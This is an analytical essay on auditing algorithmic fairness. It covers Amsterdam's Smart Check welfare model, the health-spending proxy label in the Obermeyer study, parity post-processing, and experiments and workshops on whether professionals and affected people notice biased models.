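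On the pre-pilot data, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents, who already had the higher rate, and other applicants. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports had found a bias against parents in Rotterdam's welfare model, which may be why its journalists thought to check for one in Amsterdam. An ordinary group statistic was then enough to reveal the gap.

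Amsterdam then used the reweighted model on live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June through August 2023, although the city's own accounts date its start to April. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and its bias reversed. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, which were about as likely to find something as when caseworkers did the screening.

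The city's account is more favorable to the model. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to outperform the old method and reduced false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile, but "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the same 22% relative difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 200. So the relative gap alone does not show how worried the city should have been.

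In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because nobody could promise that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Whose advice the city took

Fraud investigators worked on the model alongside data scientists from the start, and investigators re-examined the cases it flagged in the pre-pilot. But according to the published accounts, the city's analytics team discovered the first model's bias by running a test. Investigators may also have noticed something in the files that nobody wrote down.

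The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals, the reverse of the original model's pattern. This is a problem for using professional judgement as the standard for a fair model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out to the journalists that when the city stopped Smart Check, it went back to a process with biases of its own. Amsterdam promised a report on those biases and has postponed it several times.

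The clearest objections came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, most of them welfare recipients or their advocates. City staff presented the model to the council in late 2021 and answered its questions. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control over what the city did with residents' data. It also thought the scheme was disproportionate, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

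Amsterdam removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, as advised, but rejected the advice about the project itself and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, saying there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project.

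Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights specialist who advised the city informally, argued that correcting the model for migrants as a whole could leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. This is the subgroup problem that Kearns and colleagues described, and the widening gap for parents was a related side effect. In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended that the city end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the model. Groot Wassink stopped the project later that month.

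The group tests were useful in Amsterdam. Critics foresaw that the model might discriminate, but nothing published suggests that anyone foresaw a bias against women and Dutch nationals, and it took group statistics to find it. The critics' other main objection was that the city should not screen thousands of honest applicants so closely to catch a few dishonest ones. The Participation Council would still have had a case on those grounds even if Smart Check had satisfied every group criterion in the pilot.

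### When spending stood in for illness

Amsterdam had no independent record of which applications deserved investigation, so it could only compare the model with officials' judgements. Hospitals usually have more evidence to check a model against. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used such evidence in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which is still the standard example of a misleading proxy label.

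The US algorithm produced a score that helped hospitals choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th percentiles. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost over the coming year, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most.

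The researchers had data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were about $35,500 for black patients and $34,100 for white patients. An auditor who took spending as the outcome would have found that sufficiency roughly held. Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading, because black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff, so they seemed to be getting more than their share of places.

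When the researchers compared patients' health, however, they found that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, black patients also had less well controlled diabetes and higher blood pressure. The score did not reflect this difference in health because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

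A simplified example shows why a better prediction would not have helped. Suppose a hospital spends $10,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $8,000 on black patients, and its model predicts each patient's spending perfectly. The programme takes everyone above $35,000:

| Chronic conditions | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $30,000, not selected | $24,000, not selected |
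| 4 | $40,000, selected | $32,000, not selected |
| 5 | $50,000, selected | $40,000, selected |

If the outcome is "will cost more than $35,000", the model makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. If the outcome is "has at least four chronic conditions", the same model misses every black patient who has exactly four conditions, but it misses no white patients. Collecting more spending records would not fix this, because they measure cost rather than illness.

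To suspect that spending was a poor measure of need, someone had to know how money comes to be spent on a patient. An insured person who cannot take time off work may never see the specialist who would have ordered an expensive test. Some patients distrust doctors, and some doctors treat black patients differently. Obermeyer is a physician, and this kind of knowledge gave the team a reason to check. His co-author Mullainathan had also worked on the impossibility theorem for scores. The team confirmed the suspicion with a group statistic, the average number of chronic conditions at each score. This is a sufficiency check that uses chronic conditions instead of spending as the outcome.

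Doctors at the hospital helped decide which patients joined the programme, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that their choices corrected only a small part of the bias, much less than a model trained on a better label would have. Although the doctors were not auditing the algorithm, the finding makes it harder to assume that the people who work most closely with a system will notice its flaws.

The estimated harm depends on what the score is compared with. The researchers simulated a programme that kept swapping the healthiest white patients above the cutoff for sicker black patients below it, until no such swap remained. The black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation used patients' actual health, which no model can predict perfectly. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the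 highest-scoring patients when the model predicted total spending, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of illness too, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. If black patients see doctors less, the count probably understates how ill they are. Spending was the wrong label here because the programme was supposed to help the patients with the greatest need, though it may be the right one for an insurer that only wants to forecast its bills.

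The company that made the score repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with spending, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the parent of the score's developer, asking it either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

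### Enforcing parity in eight evaluations

The company repaired the health score by changing what it predicted. Leaving a model alone and adjusting its cutoffs until the groups' statistics match is cheaper, and is sometimes all an organisation can do with a model it has bought. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested such a method in eight evaluations, ranging from criminal justice to farm loans. All eight used public datasets rather than live systems, and two used the same law school records.

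The method sets a separate cutoff for each group after training, sometimes with a random element. Hardt and colleagues introduced this approach for equalized odds. Narla applied it to three common types of model and measured the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates. Enforcing demographic parity reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it started below 0.05.

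Some of the cases behind these counts:

| Dataset and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 0.351 | 0.030 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 | 0.714 |
| The same, without groups under 30 people | 0.385 | 0.187 |
| Pupils' mathematics grades, random forest | 0.235 | 0.363 |
| The same, with cutoffs chosen on fresh data | 0.235 | 0.007 |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.009 | 0.031 |

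The law school result is the best case for the method. It raised the rate at which students from minority groups were predicted to pass the bar examination from 64% of the majority's rate to 96%. Another model for the same data, built without race as a feature, achieved a similar improvement but lost 16 percentage points of accuracy.

Several of the apparent failures were measurement errors. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so one person's prediction could determine the size of the gap. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people, parity helped in 13 of the 14 cases with a large initial gap. The remaining case, the pupils' grades, improved once Narla chose the cutoffs on records the model had not been trained on. An auditor needs to make these checks before concluding that a correction has worked or failed.

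The harm to farm loans remained, but it is a small change in a gap between types of business, such as partnerships and corporations, which few people would regard as a question of fairness. The result from Lending Club, an American lender, is more worrying. One model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest, and the adjustment brought that ratio to 0.97. But the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, although only 20% actually defaulted. A lender that relied on these predictions would achieve parity by turning away about ten times as many people.

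This looks like an extreme case of levelling down, but parity may not be the only cause. The method also changed the model's objective to balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to borrowers who default and borrowers who repay. That change alone would increase predicted defaults when defaults are uncommon. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects. In either case, the problem is visible in each group's selection rate but not in the ratio between the rates, and checking those rates takes no experience in lending.

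Adjusting cutoffs cannot fix a label that measures the wrong thing. Narla's health dataset records how much care people used, and for one model the method reduced the racial gap in predicted use from 0.069 to 0.013. Obermeyer and colleagues had shown why this reduction might not help patients. If one group gets less care for the same illness, a model can predict equal use for both groups and still overlook the sickest people.

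### Tracing the cause

The researchers in the health study trained models on the same patients with the same features and changed only the label, so the label must explain why the black share of the highest scores went from 14.1% to 26.7%. The data do not establish why the hospital spent less on black patients. Distrust, poverty and doctors' decisions could each have contributed, and each would call for a different remedy outside the model.

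Amsterdam's pre-pilot allows a similar inference about reweighting. The city ran the model on the same applications before and after reweighting, and the gap by nationality nearly vanished. The reversal in the pilot is much harder to explain, because the weights stayed the same while much else changed. Different people applied, and investigations now had real consequences. The cutoff was probably too low for ordinary applications, as Lighthouse Reports suggests, but a low cutoff would not obviously reverse the bias.

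The officials who reviewed the flags may have been part of the cause. A flag counted as wrong only when an official found nothing worth investigating. If officials were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on those applicants would count as wrong, and the model would appear biased against Dutch people. That fits both the pilot and the caseworkers' earlier record, but it does not explain why the original model showed the opposite bias in the pre-pilot. The city could have tested this explanation by giving the same files to two officials, one of whom could not see the applicant's nationality. It could also have investigated a random sample of applications that the model had not flagged. Without such a check, the pilot's results cannot separate any bias in the model from any bias in the officials' judgments.

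The effect of the advice is equally unclear. The Participation Council's objections led the city to remove features, but the published comparisons cover the model before and after reweighting, so they do not show whether removing age made it fairer. Groot Wassink, the alderman, stopped the project about three weeks after De Zwart recommended doing so, but by then he also had the pilot's results and faced political criticism.

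These cases also became public because something had gone wrong and somebody had gained access to the records. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Nobody knows how many professionals have missed the bias in a model or reported bias in a fair one. To count those mistakes, researchers would have to test professionals on models whose faults the researchers already knew.

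## Experiments on whether professionals notice unfair models

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to testing whether professionals notice unfair models. They built a dashboard called FairAware, planted disparities in the data behind it, and asked 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers which group fared worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, and the HR employees did no better than the job seekers. But the dashboard displayed a fairness score for every group, so the experiment tested whether people can read metrics, which is much easier than finding unfairness unaided.

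### Reading a dashboard

FairAware describes an invented recommender that compares a candidate's skills with those a vacancy requires to decide whether to suggest the vacancy. The researchers generated 10,000 candidates. Drawing on interviews with HR staff, they gave women two fewer skills on average and a higher chance of a gap in their CV. Candidates aged 54 and over also had two fewer skills, and people who did not speak the local language were slightly less likely to have higher qualifications.

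The dashboard scores each group on four metrics:

- **Group balance** compares the group's rate of suggestions with the average rate.
- **Impact ratio** divides the group's rate by that of the most favoured group.
- **Consistency** is the share of similar candidates who received the same recommendation.
- **What-if fairness** concerns how many recommendations would change if, for example, the candidate's sex were different.

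The first two metrics are versions of demographic parity. None of the four uses an outcome, such as whether the candidate would have done the job well, so participants had no error rates to compare. The dashboard also combines the metrics into one overall score, and users can change the weights. Its main page lists the three worst-scoring groups and lets users look up the others.

After a tutorial, participants chose an attribute they thought important, such as age, and named the group within it that faced the most bias. Of their answers, 42 were correct, 14 were unclear and 14 were wrong. The unclear answers typically came from people who wrote "gender" instead of "female". Only four of the wrong answers named the wrong group, and most of the others were too vague to score as correct.

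People who spent longer on the task succeeded more often. The experiment did not assign time at random, so the extra minutes may have helped, or careful people may have taken longer. Successful participants also tended to be younger. Among the HR employees, years of experience made no detectable difference. However, with 35 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 30 percentage points or more between HR employees and job seekers.

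Professional experience had little chance to matter. A participant who looked up age could compare the groups' scores without knowing anything about recruitment. Experience would be more useful for deciding whether a low score meant the recommender was unfair. The recommender matched people on skills, and the data listed fewer skills for women. An HR employee might reasonably ask whether women lacked those skills or had left them off their CVs, but the task did not require participants to ask this.

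The task also presupposed that some group faced bias. Every attribute has a lowest-scoring group, even when the differences are trivial, so participants had no opportunity to conclude that nothing was wrong. The researchers therefore could not count false alarms, although they knew which disparities they had planted and could have included a fair recommender for comparison.

### Naming the group without understanding the score

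Participants took the same test of understanding before and after using the dashboard. The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. Job seekers accounted for the gain, and the HR employees' scores did not change significantly. Some of this small improvement may have come from taking the test twice, since no comparison group repeated it without using the dashboard.

One question concerned an impact ratio of 0.75, which could mean that 10% of men and 7.5% of women receive a suggestion. Before using the dashboard, 40 participants picked the correct meaning from a list. Sixteen of them then scored zero when they had to explain the impact ratio in their own words, even though they could still see the list.

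Neither scores on this test nor people's confidence predicted who would name the right group. Confidence was also a poor guide to what people knew. Prior familiarity with fairness metrics correlated with how well participants felt they understood the dashboard (0.51), but only weakly with their test scores (0.20, which could be due to chance). Verheyden and colleagues conclude that someone can identify the worst-scoring group and still not be ready for harder tasks, such as choosing between metrics or justifying a decision. Earlier dashboards for non-specialists, including FairHIL for loan applications, had assumed that users understood the metrics.

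The result is mildly encouraging for employers, because staff with no technical training can read a group comparison after a short introduction. Employers could probably raise the success rate by labelling the worst-scoring group on the dashboard. However, the result is not evidence that the same staff would have found the disparity by reading a folder of CVs.

### Professionals who were told that the AI discriminated

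*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and told those who received discriminatory advice what was wrong with it, so they didn't have to find the problem themselves.

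The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, then received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and chose how much of the 300 to repay. HR professionals later "hired" applicants for the adding task, and bankers "lent" to those they expected to repay. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had done.

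The professionals worked under one of three conditions:

- 460 had no AI advice.
- 474 had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

The generic AI came with a warning that relying on it might lead to discrimination. The discrimination was also visible on the screen, which showed a grade for each characteristic, so a man could have two plus signs beside his gender and a woman two minus signs.

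The professionals mostly ignored both AIs. Even when the advice favoured one applicant as strongly as it could, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, where tossing a coin would give 50%. They followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice. Yet the advice still shifted the overall pattern of choices:

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Favoured women | No clear preference | Moved towards men |
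| Nationality | Favoured Germans | Little change | Favoured Germans more |

Without AI advice, the professionals tended to favour women, so the generic AI, which favoured men, contradicted their existing preference. The researchers' two accounts differ on the size of the effect. According to the conference paper, professionals advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. The fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), describes this reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female ones. For nationality, the generic AI strengthened an existing preference for Germans, and the fair AI did not remove it. Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain type of applicant acted on that preference about as much with AI advice as without it.

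The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This conclusion is reasonable for people who approve or override one recommendation at a time. But the experiment, like studies of child welfare workers who override risk scores, is only indirect evidence about audits, because its participants did not examine the AI's results across many applicants and could not have the AI corrected or withdrawn.

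Professional knowledge was also of little use in the tasks. Without AI, the HR professionals chose applicants who completed about 59 sums, no better than applicants picked at random. Hiring experience probably does not help people predict an applicant's speed at arithmetic from age and income.

### Noticing a bias and objecting to it

One result from the same experiment does resemble an audit finding. At the end, the professionals who had used an AI rated its fairness. In both HR and banking, those with the discriminatory AI rated it about as fair as the others rated the fair one, even though the researchers had told them which kind they had.

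The professionals may not have absorbed the warning, or they may have understood it and seen nothing wrong. Before making any choices, they had rated how much each characteristic mattered to them, and Gaudeul and colleagues report that only 17% called gender irrelevant and 10% called nationality irrelevant. Someone who thinks it is reasonable to consider gender has no reason to rate an AI lower for using it. Each person also saw only one AI and had nothing to compare it with.

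In interviews afterwards, thirteen of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. An auditor on the company's payroll might feel the same. These professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, had already found that people's moral views affect what they report. They trained a simple model on the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and showed its predictions to 160 crowd workers. Half saw predictions from a version that counted being black as a sign of higher risk, and half from a version trained on data that the researchers had processed to remove most of that effect. Each worker rated the fairness of six predictions, two of which came from cases where changing the defendant's race could flip the prediction.

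On average, workers gave lower ratings to the biased version and to cases in which race could change the prediction. Some workers saw a general account of the model, such as the weight it gave each feature, while others saw an explanation of the individual case, such as a statement that the prediction would have been different had the defendant been white. Explanations of individual cases made the contrast between affected and unaffected defendants clearer. The statement about changing race worked best, but only for workers who already thought it wrong to use race. About a third of the workers considered using race acceptable or were neutral, and they rated the biased version no lower than the corrected one. The statement's advantage on the biased version appeared only once the analysis accounted for these views, so the finding needs to be replicated.

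A fairness rating therefore mixes what someone noticed with what they find acceptable. The people running an audit would learn more by first asking experts what the model does with race, which has a correct answer, and then asking whether the model should do that.

Dodge and colleagues also showed workers affected cases far more often than they would see them in practice. Changing race flipped the prediction in only 23 of the 1,015 test cases, but every worker saw two such cases among six. An auditor reading files at random would need to read about 30 to have an even chance of seeing one, and would still have to recognise it.

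### When the model uses a stand-in for gender

A lender's model usually does not include gender as a feature. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when it includes a proxy for gender instead. They took real applications for small loans, added either an invented gender or an invented university, and gave them to 350 American crowd workers. Some of the universities were women's colleges, and the model counted these against the applicant. In every round of ten applicants, it predicted that three of the five men would repay on time but only two of the five women.

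Some participants also saw an explanation, a chart of how much each feature had pushed the prediction up or down. After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model had accepted too few women. They then told some of those who had seen universities which of them were linked to women. These were the main results:

| Change | Noticed unfairness more? | Decisions more equal? |
|---|---|---|
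| Explanations added, model used gender | Yes | No, less equal |
| Explanations added, model used university | No clear change | No, less equal |
| Told about the bias and the colleges, without explanations | Yes | No clear change |
| Told about the bias and the colleges, with explanations | Yes | Yes |
| Both the information and explanations, compared with neither | Yes | No clear change |

Explanations by themselves made decisions less equal in both versions. People who saw that the model used gender were more likely to call it unfair, but they accepted fewer women than people without explanations. When the model used universities, some participants adopted its bias. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise a prediction they might otherwise have questioned. They also cite an experiment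 by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led to less fair decisions even after participants had lost access to the model.

Domain knowledge ought to help most with proxies, since a loan officer who recognised the women's colleges would not need the researchers to point them out. But the third row of the table suggests that this knowledge is not enough, because participants who knew about the colleges but could not see how the model used them became more suspicious without making more equal decisions. One participant without the list thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but didn't know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

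Practice may explain part of the improvement in the fourth row, which compares a second round with a first. So may the questions about fairness, which came between the two rounds. The last row compares different people and shows no clear gain in equality over having neither kind of help. None of the participants was a lending professional, and it is unknown whether one would do better.

Anyone with a record of the applicants' gender could have found the gap by comparing acceptance rates, whether the model used gender or universities.

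### Suspicions that turn out to be wrong

All of these experiments told participants which group to think about, or at least gave them a short list of characteristics. In an exploratory audit, the auditors have to identify groups that nobody has listed. Slice discovery software can help by sorting a model's errors into sets that seem to have something in common. A person then looks at each set and works out what the errors share.

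Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked whether people's descriptions of a model's weaknesses were correct. They recruited 15 computer science students and used a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student looked at twelve sets of 20 photographs and, for each set, described a kind of picture they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. Two slice discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, had produced some of the sets, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors.

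The researchers then looked for more pictures that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on such pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
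| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Even with Domino, roughly one suspicion in four was wrong.

A convincing pattern was no more likely to be real. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the sets that the tools produced. An example from lending shows why. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 20% of good applicants, and also 20% of the 500 seasonal workers among them, which is 100 people. A tool that searches for similar errors could show a loan officer 20 of their files, and she would naturally suspect that the model is biased against seasonal workers. She would have to look at the 400 it approved to find out that it isn't.

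The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each set, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the sets that the tools had produced. For 30% of the sets, they gave three different descriptions. Two loan officers who inspected the same errors might likewise suspect different problems, which is a reason to collect several suspicions and check them all.

The 35% success rate is not a reliable estimate for an expert who reads through a model's errors. The students had to write something about every set, even those with no pattern, whereas a loan officer could say that she saw nothing. She would also know the people in her files better than the students knew their pictures of things like broccoli. On the other hand, the pictures used to check the descriptions seem to have come from the same pool as the originals, so some errors may have helped both suggest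 and confirm a description, which would make the success rates too high. Testing the descriptions on fresh data would avoid this problem.

### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments gave domain experts a model to inspect without group scores or a warning about bias and then compared their findings with faults the researchers had planted. The HR employees had a dashboard, and the Joint Research Centre told its professionals about the bias. The other participants were crowd workers or students.

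A direct test would use models with known faults and models without them. The faults should include ordinary gaps in error rates and problems that standard metrics miss, such as training a health score on spending. Researchers would assign people at random to three conditions. In the first, experts would get the data, features, cases and errors, but no group metrics. In the second, analysts with no experience of the field would get only the metrics. In the third, experts would get everything. A fourth group, made up of laypeople, would get the same files as the first to show whether professional experience made any difference. Everyone would have the same time and could report that a model had no fault.

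An experiment would need to record which faulty models each group finds and how many sound models it wrongly condemns, as well as count its successes. Suppose six of ten models are faulty, and the analysts with metrics find four of them while the experts without metrics find three. If the experts' three are among the analysts' four, the experts have added nothing. If two of the three are new, the experts have found every faulty model that the analysts missed, but they would still be a poor replacement because they overlooked three that the analysts caught. If the experts also condemned three of the four sound models, half of their complaints would be false alarms.

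Adding the results of the first two conditions would not predict the result of the third, because metrics might show experts where to look or might lead them to stop at the first gap they see. The loan applicants' charts made people more inclined to accept a biased prediction, so more information may not always improve an audit.

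## Interviews and workshops on how experts and affected people judge fairness

In the experiments in the previous section, researchers mostly told people where to look for bias. In interviews and workshops, people have more freedom to choose what to consider, and they often raise concerns that group criteria leave out, such as whether an applicant can afford a loan or whether a lender should use a piece of information. But none of the researchers below planted faults in a model and counted how many people found them, so the answers are much better evidence of what people care about than of their ability to judge a model correctly.

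### Loan officers and data scientists at one bank

*Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022) describes separate workshops held in 2020 for six loan officers and six data scientists at an Italian bank. Each group had 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications with the decision on each. Participants could investigate the fairness of those decisions however they liked, and a researcher drew any chart they asked for.

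The loan officers repeatedly raised affordability, meaning whether an applicant's income and outgoings left enough to repay the loan. One wanted applicants borrowing for a car to be treated the same as those borrowing for healthcare: "Why should I receive a different result if I can afford something?" Group statistics do not test this unless somebody thinks to compare loans by purpose. Another officer, who had worked in a small-town branch, said that staff there know things about customers that are not recorded in the bank's system.

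The data scientists preferred to measure the whole model. They expected a choice of fairness metrics and wanted acceptance rates for combinations of features. They rarely mentioned fairness between individuals, possibly because it seemed too subjective. One asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?"

The loan officers and data scientists differed mainly in emphasis. The loan officers also compared acceptance rates between groups, and 25 of the 37 requirements drawn from the workshops came from both professions. Only the loan officers wanted a way to tell data scientists which features not to use, while only the data scientists asked where each recorded value had come from and whether it was subjective. It is a little surprising that the loan officers didn't ask this, since domain experts are supposed to be good at knowing how records come about, but they may have known the answers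 already.

Nakao and colleagues then built FairHIL, an interface with a diagram of how features may influence one another and the decision. Users can also see acceptance rates, read the raw applications, look for similar applicants who got different decisions, and define their own measure. Eight loan officers and nine data scientists tried it in one-hour sessions while thinking aloud.

All the participants valued access to the raw applications, and all the data scientists and six of the loan officers said they would compare similar applicants. They trusted the fairness metrics less because they were unsure how to use them. Four loan officers said they would define their own measure, and the officers wanted to measure affordability.

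Reading individual files also has risks. One loan officer compared a refused application with an approved one, saw that the refused applicant had asked for much more money, and thought this was probably a reason for the refusal. That may be right, but the applications had 26 features, and one plausible difference does not show what caused the decision. Another officer thought the diagram showed that age mattered more than gender or citizenship, which experience had already suggested, and said "it's like a confirmation".

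Nakao and colleagues did not measure whether anyone succeeded at the task, because they considered fairness too subjective. But they could have checked the answers to factual questions, such as whether age affects the bank's decisions more than gender does.

### Social workers and parents

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. They showed the participants synthetic data modelled on a system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child abuse hotline staff see a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate.

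The researchers asked whether a fair model should meet each of three criteria for five attributes, including the child's age and the family's race. With 12 participants, this gave 60 answers per criterion:

| Criterion | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 67% |
| Demographic parity | 43% |
| Leaving the attribute out of the model | 42% |

These percentages are less informative than they look, because most people gave much the same answer for every attribute. The 60 answers therefore amount to little more than 12 opinions. People also understood the questions differently. Some thought they were being asked whether meeting a criterion would be enough for fairness, some whether it was necessary, and others whether a model should be made to meet it. One student with social work experience opposed equalized odds because they worried about levelling down, but still wanted to know where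 the model was less accurate, so that staff could find out why.

The participants' reasons are more useful than their votes. This student pointed out that children under five are not yet at school, so fewer adults see them, and that older children may have more referrals without suffering more abuse. This matters when checking a model against referral records. Another student, who had no social work experience, wanted high-risk predictions to match the demographic data on victims as closely as possible, while accepting that the data might over-represent some groups. Cheng and colleagues warn that such matching could reinforce historical injustice.

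The participants also compared 14 pairs of cases and said which child, if either, the model should prioritise. They were unanimous about only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When the cases differed only in the child's age, six people would prioritise the younger child and five would treat both equally.

When the cases differed only in race, most participants would treat them equally. But one student argued more generally that families of colour should come first because they need more help. A high-risk flag can bring help, but it can also lead to an investigation and the removal of a child, so a family might not welcome the priority. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system, though those parents could have best said whether families would welcome it.

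### Choosing and negotiating metrics

Members of the public also tend to reject demographic parity, the simplest group comparison. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) explained eight metrics to 18 people with no background in AI and asked each to pick three for a credit-rating model. Nobody put demographic parity first, only one person chose equal opportunity, and only one chose equalized odds.

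The most popular first choice, with seven supporters, was conditional statistical parity. It requires equal selection rates among people who share some legitimate feature L, such as their credit history:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = b)

Supporters liked comparing people in similar positions, but the choice of L can hide a large disparity. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with a long credit history and 30% of those with a short one, whatever their age:

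| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | 80 | 20 |
| Short history | 20 | 80 |
| Approved | 78 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

The lender satisfies the criterion exactly. One participant objected to the metric because credit history and employment depend on age. The Italian loan officers had also noticed that young people are disadvantaged by their lack of credit history. A loan officer might know whether some other record, such as rent payments, would let the bank judge young applicants fairly.

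Six people put counterfactual fairness first, in a simpler form than the causal version described earlier. This test changes a recorded attribute such as a person's gender, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the prediction changes. A model that does not use gender passes automatically, even if it relies on a stand-in such as attendance at a women's college. Five people chose consistency between similar applicants, although others worried that nobody could define "similar" objectively. Two participants ranked these two metrics equally.

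The researchers then formed three teams, separating people with similar preferences, and asked each team to agree on a metric. One team voted out the less popular options, another insisted on unanimity and got stuck, and in the third, two members dominated the debate. All three eventually combined conditional statistical parity with one or more measures of individual fairness, but they disagreed about which should come first. Anyone using such a combination still has to choose between the criteria when a model meets one and fails another.

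### Rules about what a model may use

All eight metrics in that study came from experts. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, instead asked 18 people what fairness in credit rating meant to them, and helped them turn their answers into tests. The participants produced 47 criteria:

| Type of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
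| One existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about which features the model uses, and how | 18 | 12 |

Ten of the 18 rules about features banned certain information from training. One person ruled out gender, foreign worker status and the telephone feature. The other eight were more complicated. For example, one participant wanted credit history to count most, and gender and age not to count at all. Group criteria do not test which features a model uses or how much each one counts.

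The participants also chose groups that the law does not protect, such as unskilled workers. One wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers who use this dataset usually protect only the young. Researchers can apply ordinary metrics to these groups once somebody has named them.

A rule about features can be hard to make effective. Besides the problem of stand-ins, comparing the weights of features can mislead, because a weight depends on the feature's unit of measurement. In a logistic regression, the kind of model used here, the weight on income in euros is a thousandth of the weight on income in thousands of euros, although the predictions are the same. A rule that credit history must count more than savings therefore has to compare their weights on a common scale. The researchers also explained the model's features and their importance before asking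 about fairness, which may have encouraged people to think in those terms.

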